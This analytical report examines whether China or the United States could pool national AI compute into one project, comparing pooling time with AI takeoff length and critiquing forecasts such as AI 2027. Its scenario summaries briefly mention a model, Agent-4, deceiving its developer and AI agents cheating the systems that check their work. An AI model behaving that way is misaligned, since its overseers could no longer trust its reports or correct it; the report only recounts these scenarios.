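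The industry ministry wants China to have 9,800 exaflops of AI compute by 2030, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 9.9 million H100e, roughly what American companies had running at the end of 2025. China may well exceed the target, since its official total grew 146% in the year to September 2026 and needs to grow only about 37% a year from then.

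### A marketplace or one project

A network can connect every data center in a country without giving anyone control of them all. A computing marketplace and a single project might use the same cables and software, but they differ in who decides which user gets the chips. In a marketplace, owners keep their chips and offer spare capacity, and each customer picks a site that suits the job. In a single project, someone can stop the other customers' work and give all the chips to one training run.

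China's network is a marketplace by this standard. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that the national platform's market has more than 10,000 business users, over 200 suppliers and more than 2,000 products. Hubei province issues computing vouchers, and its main users include chip designers, health care companies and animators, according to UDN's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026).

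An NDRC spokeswoman said in June that market forces would play the decisive role in building the national computing network, while the state coordinated and guided the work. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang wants stronger central scheduling but also a market-oriented approach, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026).

The table compares official totals with the compute that two national platforms can monitor or offer. Its figures come from Global Times, UDN and Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). The conversion to H100e assumes that every figure refers to 16-bit operations, although only Yicai specifies this.

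| Official figure | Date | Exaflops | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in China | End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| Compute that the National Data Administration's platform can schedule | End of 2025 | 110 | 110,000 |
| Compute that the same platform monitors | August 2026 | 1,450 | 1.5 million |
| All AI compute in China | September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |
| Compute gathered on the national computing-internet platform | September 2026 | 362 | 370,000 |

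At the end of 2025, the National Data Administration's platform could schedule only 7% of China's AI compute, equal to about 6% of OpenAI's compute. The 7% figure probably overstates the state's control, because a platform that can send jobs to a data center can't necessarily remove the jobs already there. The computing-internet platform had gathered 14% of the national total by September 2026, but it is a separate system, so the two percentages don't show a trend. A government roadmap from November still lists a unified monitoring and scheduling platform as something to build, according to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026).

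The best evidence for a more ambitious goal is an October 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. In the article, translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, the network engineer Liu Yunjie proposes to put scattered computing under unified scheduling and turn it into "one immense supercomputer". He hopes that better networks can make up for weaker chips. Publication in *Qiushi* suggests that the idea has some official support. But the article is a proposal rather than a policy, and Liu is chief scientist at a laboratory that works on such networks.

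The links in the November roadmap run at 400 and 800 gigabits per second. Epoch AI's example of training across sites uses a 51.2-terabit switch, which has 64 times the capacity of one 800-gigabit channel. A national training run would therefore need many such channels between each pair of sites.

The network could still make later pooling easier by showing officials where the chips are. Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) acknowledges that China has lacked a clear inventory of its computing resources, and reports that the industry ministry is still connecting its monitoring platform to the systems of all 31 provinces. Smuggled chips will probably not appear on the platform.

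### What Beijing wants from AI

China's leaders might not want to concentrate compute even if they could, but Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that they are serious about building AGI. The 2017 national AI plan included general AI models in its research goals. The city of Beijing helped found an institute for AGI in 2020, and in 2023 it adopted measures that included pooling compute from several clouds. In April 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi Jinping urged the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, to seize the advantage in AI. Johnson thinks leaders want both frontier breakthroughs and wide use of AI, and expect each to help the other.

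Johnson acknowledges that other commentators often see the Chinese government as mainly interested in spreading AI through the economy. Much in official documents supports this view. In its proposal for the 2026–30 plan, the Party seeks "the commanding heights of AI industrial applications", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. The Party also wants AI in 90% of industry and society by 2030, according to Prensa Libre's *Cómo China está transformando una zona rural donde se cultivan papas*.

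Johnson makes a good case that Beijing wants frontier AI as well as applications, but a weaker one that AGI is central. The Chinese term that he translates as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, including today's chatbots. One of his examples is a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of this technology, which drew over 120 companies. He also finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi that didn't use the term.

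Pooling depends largely on whether China's leaders would take chips away from factories and hospitals to speed up one laboratory. None of the documents Johnson cites orders this. Even in his account, the state builds computing centers while several companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, turn breakthroughs into products. A sudden American lead could change these priorities, but current policy gives companies and local governments little reason to prepare for a single project.

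### Local governments and idle data centers

Local officials had their own reasons to build data centers, including subsidies and pressure to show growth. Many built them without knowing who would use them. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association's finding that companies used only 34 to 41% of the racks in three western clusters, compared with a national target of 60%. Some western centers mostly stored data instead of processing it.

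By June 2026, rack occupancy had reached 71.4% nationwide, but rack counts are a poor measure of AI compute. SemiAnalysis told The Korea Times that older data centers often can't hold AI servers without expensive changes. *Study Times*, a Party newspaper, wrote in November that some centers backed by local governments had bought mid- and low-end chips that couldn't keep up with new models. A national project could probably take over such idle capacity without much resistance, but it would gain much less compute than the chip count implies.

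Xi has had trouble restraining this investment. In July 2025 he asked publicly whether every province should be developing AI and computing power, according to Al Jazeera (2025), citing the *Financial Times*. He gave a similar warning in October 2026, on a visit to the data centers at Ulanqab. Provinces might obey an emergency order faster than a general warning. But many borrowed heavily to attract industry, and would want the central government to cover their losses if it took over data centers earning money.

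Zhongwei, one of the clusters with low rack use, now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment. This should reduce waste, but more of the chips will already be in use if the state ever wants them.

### Incompatible chips and rival companies

Computing from different data centers is less interchangeable than electricity from different power plants. Hanso reports that data centers in western China couldn't run some jobs from eastern customers because the hardware or software didn't match. Renting a private line of one gigabit per second cost about 160,000 yuan (about $22,000) a month, three quarters of the total cost of some jobs. A state project could afford better lines, but the chips would still be incompatible.

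The 80% rule in the draft plan would reduce the number of American chips in the network, but Chinese chips also come from several makers. The nine types that passed the security review include chips from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads. If the state builds its network mainly from these chips, its share of China's compute will grow faster than its share of the compute suited to frontier training, because private companies would still have most of the Nvidia chips.

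Taking those chips would be expensive. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pay for much of China's new AI compute out of their own profits, and they invest partly to beat one another. If the government took over ByteDance's chips, the company would have little reason to buy more, and the state might have to replace up to $70 billion of investment a year. Leaders could avoid some of this cost by taking only part of each company's compute, but the companies would presumably offer their worst chips first.

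### Earlier technology drives

China's nuclear weapons programme is the strongest precedent for central command. A special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai directed ministries, factories and research institutes, and China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The state already employed the scientists and owned the factories, and a test explosion showed clearly whether the project had worked.

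The semiconductor drive is closer to the present situation because it relies on companies and local governments. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014. HSMC, a chip maker in Wuhan and one of the most ambitious local projects, collapsed without producing commercial chips. In 2022, the authorities investigated the head of the national fund for suspected corruption.

Other investments have done much better. The memory chip maker YMTC plans to buy 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, up from 50% for its third, according to UDN's *陸拚資料中心建設、赴歐搶算力* (2026), citing Reuters. This progress took about a decade of steady investment. Neither drive required the state to merge successful, competing private companies.

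## Time needed to pool compared with the length of takeoff

A government that started pooling compute during a takeoff would need at least several months to finish, and research would probably slow down in the meantime. If the takeoff lasted only half a year, the project might never make up the lost time. There is little evidence on how long either pooling or a takeoff would take.

### How long each stage takes

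No government has pooled AI compute on this scale, so the ranges below are rough judgements from a few precedents.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision | Days | A year or more | The United States took over its railroads almost nine months after entering the First World War |
| Legal authority | Days | 9 months or more | The railroad law already existed; the munitions makers' agreement of 2026 took nine months to prepare |
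| Ending or overriding contracts | Days | 3 months or more | Priority orders override other contracts; SpaceX can end Anthropic's rental on 90 days' notice |
| Moving workloads | Weeks | A few months | SpaceX promised to hand over Colossus 1 within a month |
| Adapting software | Weeks | A year or more | Familiar chips need little work; DeepSeek reportedly struggled to train on Huawei's |
| Clearing staff | Days | 8 months | Governments can waive checks; an American top-secret clearance has recently taken about eight months |
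| Merging research teams | 4 months | A year or more | Los Alamos; Google's merger of its two AI laboratories |

The railroad takeover shows how fast a government can act once it has decided to. The US government took control on 28 December 1917, two days after President Woodrow Wilson announced the takeover, under a law Congress had passed in August 1916. But the country had been at war since April 1917, and the railroads had spent most of that time trying to coordinate voluntarily. The takeover also didn't clear the lines immediately. In January 1918, congestion and severe cold left coal so short that the government closed most factories east of the Mississippi for five days. Railroads were also easier to combine than AI compute would be, since they used the same gauge and already ran each other's freight cars.

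The Manhattan Project took much longer. In October 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt approved the effort to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves took command in September 1942, and the first test took place in July 1945. Much of that time went into building factories for uranium and plutonium, whereas an AI project would start with chips that already work. The Los Alamos laboratory is a better precedent for merging research teams. Groves chose the site in November 1942, and scientists began arriving about four months later. Most came from universities, though, and had no competing products to protect.

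Google merged its AI laboratories Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, and the combined laboratory released its first Gemini model that December. These dates don't show how much the merger slowed their research, if at all. The two laboratories had the same owner and used the same chips, so a forced merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably take longer.

Even new construction can be quick in exceptional cases. xAI built the first Colossus data center in 122 days, although Epoch AI puts the usual time at one to two years. Berg and Ho note that people in the industry typically consider even 16 months very impressive for such a project. Handing over a finished site is faster still, but in the case of Colossus 1, SpaceX wanted to rent it out and Anthropic already used Nvidia chips. An owner who opposed the transfer could delay it by withholding technical help, even without winning in court.

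### Which stages can overlap

Once a government has decided to pool, engineers can adapt software while lawyers deal with contracts and security officers check staff. But the government can't transfer chips until it has legal authority or the owners' consent, and rival researchers are unlikely to share their code before they know who will lead the project.

In a fast case, the legal power exists, the owners hand over their chips within a month, and the software and teams need another three months to work well together, so pooling takes four months after the decision. If officials instead spend nine months negotiating a voluntary agreement and engineers then need a year to make unfamiliar chips useful, pooling takes almost two years.

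AI could shorten the software stage more than any other, because it can write and test code for new chips. Anthropic's staff say they are about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such self-reports are probably too high, and some engineering work still has to wait for tests on the actual chips. AI could also help lawyers read thousands of contracts, but it can't make a court or Congress decide faster.

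Clearing staff depends more on how much risk officials will accept. Many researchers at American laboratories are foreign citizens, who generally can't get a full clearance. The Manhattan Project made exceptions, though. Enrico Fermi, who led the first reactor experiment, was legally an enemy alien until October 1942.

Merging the research teams becomes less important as AI takes over the research. A project could then run copies of the leading firm's AI researchers on its new chips before the human teams had learned to work together.

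### How long a takeoff might last

Estimates of takeoff length use different start and end points. Davidson and Houlden, writing for Forethought, estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in less than one year, counting from when AI can fully automate AI research.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, starts earlier, with an "automated coder" that can replace a project's entire coding staff. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can automate all AI research. The endpoint is superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

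Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a 30% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years. With his settings, the model produced 26% and 43%. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip production and the wider economy.

Newer evidence suggests that a takeoff may already have begun, at least by a loose definition. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the company's internal data. Its main finding, as The Indian Express reports, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth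 in training compute didn't cause it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, less than 14 months after their forecast. If they are right, a slow pooling effort that began at the end of 2026 would finish too late to have much effect.

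Their forecast deserves some caution. They published it quickly and warn that it may contain errors. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from METR's work. Their model is also sensitive to assumptions that nobody can measure well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one parameter can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

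The 2032 date in that February title is a slower forecast, although it predates METR's findings at Anthropic. It is also a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how long a takeoff would last afterwards. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

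A takeoff could also stall until the project got more hardware, as it does in some runs of the AI Futures Model. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a new model and releasing it. It also estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build. A takeoff that had to wait for new factories would leave plenty of time to pool compute.

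### A break-even example

Suppose pooling takes 4 months. During that time, research runs at half the speed the largest project would have had without pooling. Afterwards, it runs at 1.5 times that speed.

In a 12-month takeoff, the pooled project makes 2 months of progress during the transition and 12 in the remaining 8 months, for a total of 14. In a 6-month takeoff, it makes 2 + 3 = 5 months of progress, so it would have done better without pooling. The break-even point is 8 months, because the project loses 2 months of progress during the transition and needs another 4 months at the higher speed to make them up.

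More generally, let d be the number of months that pooling takes, a the research speed during pooling and b the speed afterwards. The break-even length is:

T = d × (b − a) / (b − 1)

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even length |
|---|---|
| Original example | 8 months |
| Pooling takes 2 months | 4 months |
| Pooling takes 9 months | 18 months |
| Research stops completely during pooling | 12 months |
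| Research runs at 0.8 times normal speed during pooling | 5.6 months |
| Research runs at 1.1 times normal speed afterwards | 24 months |
| Research runs at 1.25 times normal speed afterwards | 12 months |
| Research runs at 2.2 times normal speed afterwards | 5.7 months |

The break-even point is most sensitive to the speed after pooling when that speed is close to 1. Earlier estimates for merging five equal firms included both 1.1 and 2.2. That difference alone moves the break-even point from two years to under six months. If bureaucracy or resignations cancel the gain, pooling never breaks even.

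The example may overstate the slowdown during the transition. A project could continue the leading firm's work while it takes over other firms' chips. If research speed rose steadily from 0.5 to 1.5 over the four months, it would average 1, and the project would be ahead from the end of the fourth month. Some slowdown still seems likely, because the leading firm's best engineers would have to spend time on unfamiliar clusters and colleagues.

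Progress also speeds up during a takeoff, so the tenth month may bring far more of it than the second. The example still works if a month of progress means whatever the unpooled project would have achieved in that month of its own takeoff. But a project that falls a month behind then loses more progress near the end. In the 6-month case, the pooled project finishes where the unpooled one would have been after 5 months, so it misses the last month's progress, which might have equaled several ordinary years of improvement.

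Whether pooling helps depends on how much of the takeoff is left when it begins. In a 12-month takeoff with an 8-month break-even point, officials have to start within the first four months to break even. If they start after six months, the project makes only 5 months of progress in the remaining 6.

### Preparing before takeoff

A government could avoid the timing problem by pooling early, when losing two months of research would matter relatively little. But the drawbacks of centralization, including lost competition and perhaps lost revenue, would then last longer. The gain would also be smaller at first, because extra chips speed up research less while humans still do most of the work. If the takeoff came several years later than expected, the country might have weakened its own AI industry with no benefit.

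A standing plan would be cheaper. The American military already has one for aircraft, called the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines promise to provide planes in an emergency, and in return the military gives them preference for its peacetime business. The airlines have 24 to 48 hours to ready their planes. The Pentagon called on the fleet during the Gulf War in 1990 and again in August 2021, when it used 18 aircraft to help evacuate people from Afghanistan.

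A similar agreement with cloud companies could specify which clusters they would hand over, in what order and at what price. The government could clear key staff in advance and have engineers test the leading developers' software on each type of chip every few months. These steps would remove much of the delay caused by contracts, clearances and software. They would help less with merging research teams, because rival companies wouldn't want to reveal their methods to prepare for an emergency that might never come. An airliner also arrives with a trained crew and can fly its route alone, whereas chips in a large training run have to work together.

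Running AI researchers and small experiments doesn't require fast links between sites, so a government could pool chips for that work first. The leading firm could keep its own clusters for large training runs and leave its research team unchanged.

Partial pooling might take only a month and barely disturb the firm's research. If speed fell to 0.9 during that month and then rose to 1.2, the break-even length would be 1.5 months. The gain is smaller, but partial pooling would still help in a very short takeoff. The firm's software would still have to run on the other companies' chips, and those companies would have to turn away some of their customers.

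### Early warning

Officials can start pooling compute in time only if they know that a takeoff has begun, and much of the relevant evidence is inside the companies. METR's investigation took 11 weeks, and its report came out about a year after the acceleration began. The speedup came from unreleased internal models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a reasonable case for keeping the details from competitors, but it doesn't apply to officials who can see them in confidence.

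Mowshowitz argues that outsiders should have updated their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. But a government may hesitate to reorganise an industry on the word of companies that benefit from impressive claims. Information about the technology and its risks has come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

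Even with better information, politicians may wait until the takeoff is obvious. Before then, pooling would hurt particular companies and their customers, while its benefit would depend on a disputed forecast. Wilson had a war and visibly congested railroads to justify his order, and he still tried voluntary coordination first. In an AI takeoff, comparable evidence might be a model that plainly outperforms the best human researchers. By the AI Futures Project's definitions, that model would appear well after the automated coder, leaving much less time to pool.

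Officials could agree in advance on measurements that would trigger each step. For example, a sustained doubling in the pace of progress could start software tests and staff clearances, and fuller automation could start the transfer of chips. A false alarm at the first step would do little harm, but one at the second would disrupt several of the country's most valuable companies, so officials would probably take longer to gather stronger evidence before transferring chips.

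## How scenario forecasts model centralization

Scenario forecasts put dates and numbers on pooling compute, so readers can see the assumptions they require and check some of their predictions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed example, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research. China starts pooling its compute in mid-2026, and in one of the story's two endings, the United States does the same in November 2027. The leading developers are invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

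### Shares of world compute

In a supplement to the scenario, Dean forecasts who will use the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, assuming for illustration that OpenAI is the leading American company.

| User | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google's frontier AI work | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta's frontier AI work | 4% | 6% |
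| All five US developers | 21% | 65% |
| China's frontier AI work | 2% or 3% | 12% |

In the forecast, the five American developers together have 5.4 times as much compute as the Chinese effort at the end of 2027, but OpenAI alone has 1.7 times as much. The second ratio is smaller because the forecast counts China as one project and the United States as five.

Dean doesn't derive the unification of Chinese AI development from any data. The supplement lists Chinese frontier development as a single user even in 2024, when several Chinese companies were competing. In 2025, ByteDance's AI developers probably had 14 to 24% of the compute that Chinese firms could use. If China stayed that divided, its largest project would have 2 to 3% of world compute at the end of 2027, and OpenAI would have 6 to 11 times as much.

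Dean expects China to use about 13% of the world's compute. Its break-even share against OpenAI's 20% would be 20 / 13, or 154%, so China would not match OpenAI even if it put all its compute into one project.

Dean's forecast of the world total is better supported than the forecast of companies' shares in 2027. Dean expects chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by advanced packaging and fast memory, and chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year. Together, these rates would raise the world total from about 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Companies' announced spending supports the ownership estimates for 2025, but the shares for 2027 rely much more on judgement. Dean assumes that Google will raise the portion of its fleet used for frontier AI from about 30% to 90%, and Meta from about 30% to 80%, but gives little argument for either increase.

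The supplement also gives inconsistent figures for China's starting point. In one place, China devotes 20% of its compute to frontier AI in late 2024, which comes to 3% of the world's compute. In another, it devotes 40%, but this is listed as only 2% of the world's compute. Since China used about 14% of the world's compute, 40% of that would be nearly 6%. The forecast for 2027 is the same either way, but reaching 90% requires a 4.5-fold increase from 20% and only a 2.25-fold increase from 40%.

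The forecast also has a smaller inconsistency about xAI. In it, the company owns 9% of the world's compute and supposedly uses only its own chips, yet its share of use is 12%. If its share of use were also 9%, the ratio between the national efforts would be 5.2 to 1.

In the forecast, the five American developers divide their compute almost as evenly as they did in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Their predicted shares are as concentrated as those of 4.4 equal projects, compared with 4.5 in Epoch AI's estimates. OpenAI's predicted share of world compute grows mainly because the five developers together gain share from other users.

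### How China centralizes in *AI 2027*

In the story, China has about 3 million H100e in mid-2026, or 12% of the world's total. Its leader concludes that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI and starts to nationalise AI research. At first, companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of the year, they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centers, so that one campus might train a model while another produces data for it. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by DeepCent, which has almost half of China's compute from the start.

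The government also builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. It sends over 80% of new chips there in mid-2026, over 90% by the end of the year and nearly all of them by August 2027. The zone has 2 million H100e (40% of China's compute) in February 2027 and 5 million (60%) in August.

Directing every new chip to one project is a fairly realistic way for a government to concentrate compute quickly. If a country's stock grows 2.25-fold in a year, chips less than a year old make up 56% of it, so the project could have more than half of the national stock within a year without the government moving any old chips. The project would also get the newest chips. But the companies that would have bought those chips would have to do without them, and the government would have to pay for the chips if the companies stopped investing.

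In the main text of AI 2027, almost all of China's compute goes to DeepCent by August 2027. A note puts the share at 75%, with 60 percentage points in the Centralized Development Zone and 15 used elsewhere for less sensitive work. China has 10% of the world's compute at that point, so the note's figure gives DeepCent 7.5%. OpenBrain has 20%, which is about 2.7 times DeepCent's share rather than the two times implied by the main text.

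The scenario also assumes that China quickly overcomes the difficulty of using mixed chips. DeepCent starts with several types of lower-quality chip and software that is slower and fails more often. After stealing OpenBrain's Agent-2 model, it uses the model to bring its efficiency close to the American level in about a month. AI may well speed up this engineering, but a month is very optimistic for millions of chips. If DeepCent's efficiency stayed at 73% of OpenBrain's, as in an earlier example, OpenBrain's advantage in usable compute would be 3.7 to 1.

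### How the United States merges its projects

American officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, but the president's advisers from the technology industry warn against disrupting a successful company. In August, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take OpenBrain's competitors' data centers and give them to the company.

The government carries out a version of this plan only in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, has been deceiving the company, and replaces it with a weaker model that is easier to monitor. As a result, OpenBrain loses much of its lead over DeepCent. In November 2027, to protect the remaining lead, the president uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of world compute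 from 20% to 50%.

The United States has 70% of the world's compute, so when OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from about 20% to about 50%, its share of US compute rises from 29% to 71%. The remaining US compute runs critical services, sits in many small clusters, or is otherwise too hard to gather and secure.

In Dean's forecast, the market increases the leading company's share of world compute by a larger factor than the government does. The share grows fourfold before any merger, from 5% to 20%, and the merger then multiplies it by 2.5. A merger of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025 would have multiplied the leader's share by 3.5, as OpenAI then had a smaller share of national compute than OpenBrain has in the story.

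Legally, the merger depends more on consent than on the Defense Production Act, which no longer lets the government requisition property. The companies' leaders get positions in the new organization, accept token payments for their compute and don't sue. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that a takeover against the leaders' will would be a huge political and legal nightmare. The story doesn't explain why shareholders would accept token payments for assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

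The merger is also very fast. The president acts in November, and OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute in December. Even in the fast case estimated earlier, pooling takes four months after the decision.

### What pooling achieves in the story

Pooling keeps China in the race but doesn't put it ahead. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027. The theft of Agent-2 accounts for some of that progress, and the story doesn't separate the effect of the theft from that of pooling. OpenBrain still does research about twice as fast, mainly because it has more compute. In the race ending, where the American companies never merge, DeepCent is three months behind by November.

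The American merger has a surprisingly small effect. In February 2028, OpenBrain's best model makes AI research 200 times as fast as it would be without AI, and DeepCent's makes it 150 times as fast. If these speedups were the whole difference between the projects, five times the compute would make research only 1.33 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ (the exponent that relates research speed to research effort) of about 0.18.

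The return to compute in the story could be higher. Each multiplier compares a project with its own pace without AI, so it may leave out part of what extra chips add. OpenBrain also uses a type of model that its researchers chose for transparency instead of speed. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 40%. If that slowdown comes on top of the 150-fold multiplier, OpenBrain's research is 2.2 times as fast as DeepCent's, which would imply a λ of about 0.5.

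OpenBrain uses most of the merger's benefit to make up for its slowdown. It goes from equal capability in December to a small lead in February, while using a safer model than the one it gave up. A merger could let a country develop AI more cautiously without falling behind, provided the merged project's leaders choose to use their advantage that way.

### Other forecasts of government control

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 but is less specific about compute. Aschenbrenner thought the project might look more like defense contracting than outright nationalisation. The government, cloud companies and AI laboratories might form a joint venture, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The purpose would be to protect secrets from China, put the technology under a proper chain of command and keep a lead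 large enough to leave time for safety.

"Situational Awareness" predicts the size of the largest training clusters, but not the share of American compute that a government project would have. The forecast is about 1 million H100e and 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 million H100e in 2028 and 100 million in 2030. These numbers extend a trend in training compute. The prediction of a government project relies instead on historical comparisons, including how suddenly governments responded to COVID-19 in early 2020. Better data on chips could support the cluster forecast but would provide little evidence about whether a government project will happen.

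Europe 2031, a scenario from mid-2026, is mainly about who can use frontier AI. In it, the United States and China both ban openly released frontier models in 2027. In 2029, the US government starts rationing access to American models by country, and most of Europe loses half of the compute it gets from American cloud companies. By 2031, a handful of people in San Francisco, Washington and Beijing hold most of the power. The published summary mentions no merger of American or Chinese laboratories, so in this scenario a government can apparently decide who uses AI while several companies still own and develop it.

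Europe 2031 forecasts compute by region, so its figures can't give the ratio between the largest projects. It forecasts that in 2031 the United States will have a little under 70% of world compute, China 15% and Europe about 5%, measured by electrical power. The ratio between the United States and China would then be 4.6 to 1. But Chinese chips do less computing per watt. China now has 11.5% of the world's AI compute by power and only about 5% in H100e. If that difference in efficiency persisted, the American advantage in 2031 would be about 11 to 1 in H100e.

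The forecast also includes an alternative in which Europe reaches a 15% share, mostly taken from the United States. Europe would do this by building more data centers across many countries and attracting American companies. Measured by power, its share would be as large as China's, but using all of it for one European project would still require bringing those companies and governments under one command.

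### Later work by the AI Futures Project

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same group as *AI 2027*, which predicted a race, but it recommends a way out of one. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Because it is explicitly a recommendation, it is poor evidence about whether governments will intervene. It does show that strong government control over AI can have a purpose other than winning a race.

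One reason to want such control is that companies may not slow down on their own. Kokotajlo asked about a hundred people, around 40% of them employees of frontier AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its research would be. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical answer was three months, and people expected the company to give up only a third of that lead for safety. The answers came from a show of hands at a talk rather than a careful survey. But a three-month lead would be shorter than the time pooling takes in the fast case, so rivals could catch up before a government had finished merging the companies.

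The group's quantitative work is mostly about when AI will automate research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods for predicting when the automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on revenue. The forecast can suggest when a government might want to pool compute, but whether it would do so is a separate political judgement.

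### Scenarios in which development stays divided

In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, progress slows because developers run short of useful data and AI agents learn to cheat the systems that check their work. American investment stalls, and from 2027 attention shifts to smaller, cheaper models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities. A much larger training run wouldn't produce a much better model then, so a government would gain little from merging frontier projects, and the national compute total would matter more than the compute of the largest project.

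Development could also stay divided while progress continued. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a future in which AI is very capable, cooperation is weak, and developers neglect safety because they are racing. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, US development also stays divided, since OpenBrain reaches superintelligence without taking over any competitor.

The table compares the scenarios and forecasts that say something about who gathers compute or control.

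| Forecast | Who and when | Means | Share of national compute | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, China | State-led collective, from mid-2026 | Government orders; new chips go to one site | 75% by August 2027 | China stays two to three months behind |
| *AI 2027*, US slowdown ending | OpenBrain and five competitors, November 2027 | DPA, with the companies' consent | 71% | Small lead with a safer model |
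| *Situational Awareness* | US government, laboratories and cloud companies, by 2027 or 2028 | Contracts or a joint venture | None given | Protects secrets and a lead |
| *Europe 2031* | US government controls access, from 2029 | Rationing by country | None given | Europe loses access and influence |
| *AI 2040* | US and Chinese governments, before 2030 | Joint slowdown | None given | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 |
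| Plateau | No one | None | None given | Smaller models spread widely |

### The leading company's share against the forecast

Dean's prediction for the leading company was close for 2025. The supplement puts that company's share of world compute at 9% from July 2025 to February 2026, counting all available chips, including those not yet installed. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 9% of the 20 million sold by then. Its share of the compute running worldwide was higher, at 11 to 15% based on Epoch AI's estimates, because that total excludes chips not yet installed.

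The forecast for the five American developers together was also on track. At the end of 2025, they had about 31% of all chips sold, the same share they would have reached by growing at a constant yearly rate from Dean's 21% in 2024 to 65% in 2027.

The story overestimated OpenBrain's compute. In it, OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100 equivalents and 2 gigawatts in late 2025, while OpenAI actually had 1.74 million and 1.9 gigawatts. Dean's supplement implies about 1.6 million H100 equivalents for OpenBrain, so the two parts of the forecast are inconsistent.

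It is less clear whether the leading company will reach 20% by the end of 2027. OpenAI would have to more than double its share in two years. If its compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, as in Epoch AI's illustration, its share will rise from 9% to only about 16%. The ratio would then be 1.3 to 1 instead of the predicted 1.7 to 1, assuming China had unified as Dean expected.

### China's compute and the predicted merger

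The prediction of China's total was also fairly accurate. The scenario gives China 3 million H100e in mid-2026, and estimates for that autumn imply about 3 million inside the country, plus more than a million rented abroad.

This is despite a weakness that *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* points out: the supplement's forecast of chip production almost completely ignores China. Dean based that forecast mainly on TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, and the memory maker SK Hynix. But according to Epoch AI, China now gets more of its AI compute from Huawei than from Nvidia, as measured by the chips' rated speed.

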